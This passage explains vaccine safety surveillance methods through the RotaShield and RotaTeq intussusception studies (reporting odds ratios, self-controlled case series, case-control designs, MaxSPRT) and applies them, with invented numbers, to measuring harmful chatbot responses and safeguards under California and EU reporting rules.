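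Two small studies gave more cause for concern. A health plan in northern California had one case within a week of vaccination among 16,627 doses, and Minnesota had three among roughly 53,000. Both rates were about six times the usual one, but neither study had enough cases to be conclusive. CDC nevertheless recommended on 16 July that doctors postpone vaccination, because the weak evidence from all three sources suggested harm and better data were due within months. Waiting also carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

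Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, confirmed the danger, finding that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher than usual 3 to 14 days after the first dose. A full national programme would have caused one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The VAERS total had looked ordinary only because people had reported few of the cases. By the end of 1999 VAERS had 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August. Vaccination had largely stopped in July, so publicity probably prompted many of the later reports.

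### Trials of 70,000 infants

RotaShield's successors had to pass much larger trials. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck designed the trial of its vaccine, RotaTeq. The planners expected only about eight cases of intussusception among 60,000 infants, too few to measure a small increase in risk, so they aimed to rule out a large one.

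As each case was confirmed, an independent board learned whether the infant had received the vaccine or a placebo. The board could stop the trial if the lower end of the 95% interval for the relative risk rose above 1. In simulations, a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield triggered this rule 85% to 91% of the time, and a vaccine with no added risk triggered it 6% of the time. For RotaTeq to pass at the end, the upper limit on its relative risk also had to be 10 or less. Results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet that condition, so Merck enrolled another 10,000.

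*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports intussusception within 42 days of a dose in six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4. This is good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

Later surveillance found a smaller risk of intussusception. Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013), in *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, estimated 1.1 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received a first dose of RotaTeq. At 1.5 per 100,000, the expected excess in the vaccine arm of Merck's trial would have been about half a case. An earlier American study of 309,844 first doses found no significant increase, but its confidence interval did not exclude an excess of 1.5 per 100,000.

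*Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* (2014) estimated 5.3 excess cases per 100,000 infants for Rotarix, GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine. All these figures are well below RotaShield's 11 to 21 per 100,000, and both newer vaccines remained in use.

### Finding a signal in reports

A database such as VAERS holds reports of harm but no record of everyone who took the product. Analysts can still use disproportionality analysis to check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The table shows invented reports to a database of AI incidents.

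| | Harmful advice on self-harm | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The invented service | A = 30 | B = 270 |
| Other chatbots | C = 100 | D = 2,900 |

The reporting odds ratio, as *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* defines it, is

(A/B) / (C/D) = (30/270) / (100/2,900) = 3.2

To get the 95% interval, analysts take the logarithm of this ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D), and convert both results back. Here the interval runs from 2.1 to 4.9, and its lower end is above 1. The service therefore has a signal, and someone should read the 30 reports.

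The ratio does not estimate how often the service gives harmful advice, because the table does not include the number of conversations. The ratio would be 3.2 whether the 30 reports came from 1% of the about 3,000 harmful responses the service would produce in a month without its safeguard, or from all the harmful responses on a service that produced only 30.

The ratio can also change even if the service causes the same amount of harm. If press coverage tripled the self-harm reports about other chatbots, the ratio would fall to 1.1 and the signal would disappear. If the company fixed the problems behind half of its other complaints, the ratio would rise to 6.4. *Safety of lecanemab in real-world patients with Alzheimer's disease* therefore uses such ratios only to screen for signals, and bases its rates on patients whose time on the drug the researchers recorded.

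To turn reports into a rate, analysts need to know what share of cases people report. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) estimated this share for RotaShield by linking VAERS to other studies, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose an audit of logs finds 60 harmful replies, users report 20, and six replies are on both lists. If the lists are independent, users report about 6/60, or 10%, of harmful replies, which implies a total of 200. However, blatantly harmful replies are easier for both auditors and users to recognise, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

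Public databases of AI incidents are the nearest counterpart to VAERS, but they draw heavily on news stories, so they over-represent dramatic harms and famous companies. A company's own "report this reply" button collects more cases, with the conversation attached, but users who welcomed a harmful answer are the least likely to report it.

### Reports that the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the nature and date of the incident. The list does not include a denominator,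 such as the number of conversations in the same period. The public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes.

The law does little to help measure an ordinary safeguard. It focuses on catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A harmful reply to one person in crisis would not normally qualify. Outsiders cannot obtain the reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual report on the incidents is due on 1 January 2027.

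The European Union's AI Act covers smaller harms. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, a single death or serious harm to one person's health is a serious incident. But a provider can report only the harms it learns about and connects to its model.

### Each person as their own comparison

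Infants whose parents choose a vaccine may differ from other infants in ways that affect their health. Self-controlled designs avoid this problem by comparing different periods in the same person's life. The self-controlled case series, originally developed for vaccines, includes only people who had the event. *Core Concepts* explains that the method estimates how likely the event is to occur shortly after the exposure, given when the exposure took place.

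Yih and colleagues used a close relative of this method for RotaTeq. They counted confirmed cases in the seven days after the first dose and in days 22 to 42, when they expected any effect to have passed. There were five cases in the first period and three in the second, which was three times as long. The crude relative risk is therefore

(5/7) / (3/21) = 5

This estimate is too low, because intussusception becomes much more common as infants grow from two months to six. The infants were older in the comparison period, so more cases would have occurred then even without the vaccine. Adjusting for age raised the estimate to 9.1, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 39. A different age curve gave 7.0. The estimate of 9.1 implies that about 89% of the five early cases, or 4.5, were excess cases. Dividing 4.5 by 507,874 first doses and correcting for missing medical records gives the estimate of 1.1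 per 100,000.

Doctors who knew about a recent vaccination might also have looked harder for the condition. Yih and colleagues calculated that for this extra attention alone to produce a significant result, doctors would have had to miss 8 of 11 cases in the comparison period, which seems unlikely. Checking the diagnoses mattered more, because reviewers confirmed only 124 of the 267 possible cases with medical records.

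A chat company could use a self-controlled design during a staggered rollout of a new feature, such as memory of past conversations. For each user, it would compare the rate of harmful conversations in the first week with the feature to the rate in the user's other weeks.

Events that change a person's later exposure or observation cause more problems. Someone who switches the feature on during a crisis was already at higher risk that week. A crisis banner appears when a conversation looks most dangerous, so the following week would usually be calmer even if the banner did nothing. A user who is badly harmed may never return, which shortens the period needed for comparison.

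### Starting from the people who were harmed

A case-control study starts with people who had the event and compares their past exposures with those of similar people who did not. It suits rare harms because investigators need detailed records for only a small number of people. Murphy and colleagues found 429 infants with intussusception in 19 states and matched them by age and hospital of birth to 1,763 healthy infants, about four for each case. A separate study that followed groups of children needed records for 463,277 children.

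Studies commonly use four controls per case because further controls add little precision. The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to 1/cases + 1/controls, so four controls per case give 80% of the precision of an unlimited number. If only 50 injured users are known, adding thousands of uninjured users cannot make up for the small number of cases.

The definition of exposure matters more. In the RotaShield study, 74 of the infants with intussusception (17.2%) and 226 of the controls (12.8%) had received the vaccine at some time, which gives a crude odds ratio of (74/355) / (226/1,537), or 1.4. The odds ratio is 22 only when the comparison is limited to days 3 to 14 after the first dose, because most vaccinated infants were outside that dangerous period at any given moment.

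A company that learned of 50 users injured after conversations with its chatbot could match each to four other users of similar age, country and amount of use. Reviewers would then read the logs of all 250 people and compare how many in each group had long conversations, used an older model or had a filter disabled. The result would be an odds ratio, which is close to the relative risk when the harm is rare. The company would still need the base rate from another source to calculate how many extra injuries occur.

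If the 50 cases came from lawsuits, they would over-represent families who had found a harmful conversation on a phone, and the chatbot would look more dangerous than it is. Cases from hospital records would avoid that bias, as long as researchers chose them without knowing who had used a chatbot.

### Counting against a known denominator

Health plans have records of how many members received a vaccine and which of those members later went to hospital. They can therefore calculate how many cases of a suspected harm to expect and compare the actual count with that number every week. This active surveillance needs a sequential test, because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm.

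The usual choice is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Wald's original test requires investigators to specify one increase in risk, such as a doubling. MaxSPRT uses whichever increase fits the data best. Suppose c events have occurred when μ were expected. If the true rate is R times the expected one, the Poisson probability of c events is proportional to e^(−Rμ) × Rᶜ, which is highest when R = c/μ. The logarithm of the ratio between this maximum and the value at R = 1 is

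LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

Investigators set the LLR to zero if c is no larger than μ. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes the rest of the procedure, in which investigators calculate a critical value before surveillance begins, using the planned number of looks and the expected amount of data. They declare a signal the first time the LLR exceeds that value.

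In the Rotarix study, researchers found six cases of intussusception within a week of vaccination, after 207,955 doses, when past rates predicted 0.72. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is 6 × ln(6/0.72) − 5.28, or 7.4, far above the critical values of 3 to 4 that are typical for surveillance of this size.

Chat logs provide an even better denominator because a company can count every conversation. Suppose the invented service monitors another harm that normally occurs in one in a million conversations, or about once a day. It plans to test daily for 30 days, using a critical value of about 3.7 to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

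| Expected events so far | Fewest events for a signal with MaxSPRT | Fewest events at a single planned look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 20 | 34 | 29 |
| 30 | 47 | 40 |

If a new model doubles the rate, the service will have about 20 events by day 10 and a better than even chance of a signal. A single analysis on day 30 would need fewer events for significance but would leave the model running for another 20 days.

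The expected count is the weak point. Researchers building the rapid surveillance system at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health plans, tested it on two types of whooping cough vaccine. The older type appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the opposite of what trials had shown. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* traces the error to strong trends in the recorded seizure rates, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. A chat company would make the same mistake if it improved its judge and then compared this month's flags with last year's.

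Relabelling old conversations with the new judge fixes that comparison but can change data the test has already used. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume that the data from earlier looks stay the same. If the company relabels the first ten days on day 11, the planned critical value may no longer give the intended false-positive rate.

Investigators can check a surveillance system with negative controls, which are products or outcomes that should show no effect. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that MaxSPRT, tested on records from about eight million people, detected known harms for four of five drugs and raised no signal for two antihistamines used as negative controls. A chat company could run its surveillance system on a model it had not changed. A signal there would suggest that the users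 or the judge had changed.

### Why chatbots are harder to watch than vaccines

CDC says RotaShield's risk was discovered because the condition was distinctive, followed soon after vaccination, and affected about one infant in 10,000. Rarer harms are harder to detect, such as the paralysis that oral polio vaccine caused once in 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, and CDC considers harms that develop slowly harder still. A delusion that grows over months of conversation with a chatbot has no obvious date of onset, and people also develop delusions without chatbots.

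A vaccine also stays much the same for years, so Yih and colleagues could combine records from 2004 to 2011. Even then, their main result was based on eight cases. A chat company may change its model every month. If the invented service did so, each version would have about 30 million conversations and, at a rate of one harm in 10 million, an average of three events. Combining several versions gives more events, but one bad release may not show up in the average.

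It is also harder to attribute an injury to a chatbot than to a vaccine. Vaccination records identify the brand and date, whereas a person in distress may use three chatbots and a search engine in one evening, and each company sees only the activity on its own product. The hospital that treats the person sees none of the conversations, and the companies seldom learn about the admission. Most companies will therefore have to count harmful responses as a surrogate for injuries.

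Users find ways around safeguards, so a low rate of harmful responses may not last. But an AI company has complete logs of its own service and can withdraw a bad model within hours. It therefore benefits more from faster surveillance than a vaccine maker does, because a vaccine maker cannot take back doses already given.

### Added harm and prevented harm

All these methods can show that a product causes harm, but they are much worse at showing that a safeguard prevents it. MaxSPRT, for example, treats every count below the expected count as zero evidence, so it can never signal a benefit. Investigators could reverse the test, but a fall below the expected count would still have many possible causes. The reporting odds ratio cannot detect a safeguard that reduces all complaints about a product by the same proportion. If a safeguard halved every kind of complaint about the invented service,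 the counts would fall from 30 and 270 to 15 and 135, and the ratio would stay at 3.2.

A low number of reports doesn't show that a product is safe. In June 1999, VAERS held fewer reports of intussusception in the week after a RotaShield dose than would be expected by chance, yet the vaccine was causing the condition. Reports can also rise when a safeguard works. Suppose a safeguard halves harmful responses from 100 to 50 a day, and its warning message includes a link for reporting problems. If the share of harmful responses that users report rises from 2% to 8%, daily reports will double from two to four.

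The reports did not show RotaShield's benefits either, because nobody files a report about a child who did not fall ill. Those benefits were visible only in trials with a control group. The US had about 4 million births a year, so a full programme would have caused some 420 to 860 extra cases of intussusception annually. The country also had more than 50,000 hospital stays for rotavirus a year, and in trials the vaccine had prevented almost all such stays. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that the American decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more damage.

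A company that wants to know whether its safeguard still prevents harm after launch therefore needs to leave some current users without it, such as a small random holdout. On the invented service, a 1% holdout needs about a month to detect a halving of harm, so if the model changes monthly, the result will be out of date almost as soon as it is available. A 5% holdout takes less than a week and leaves almost the same total number of conversations unprotected, so a larger, shorter holdout after each release is better for checking a new model.
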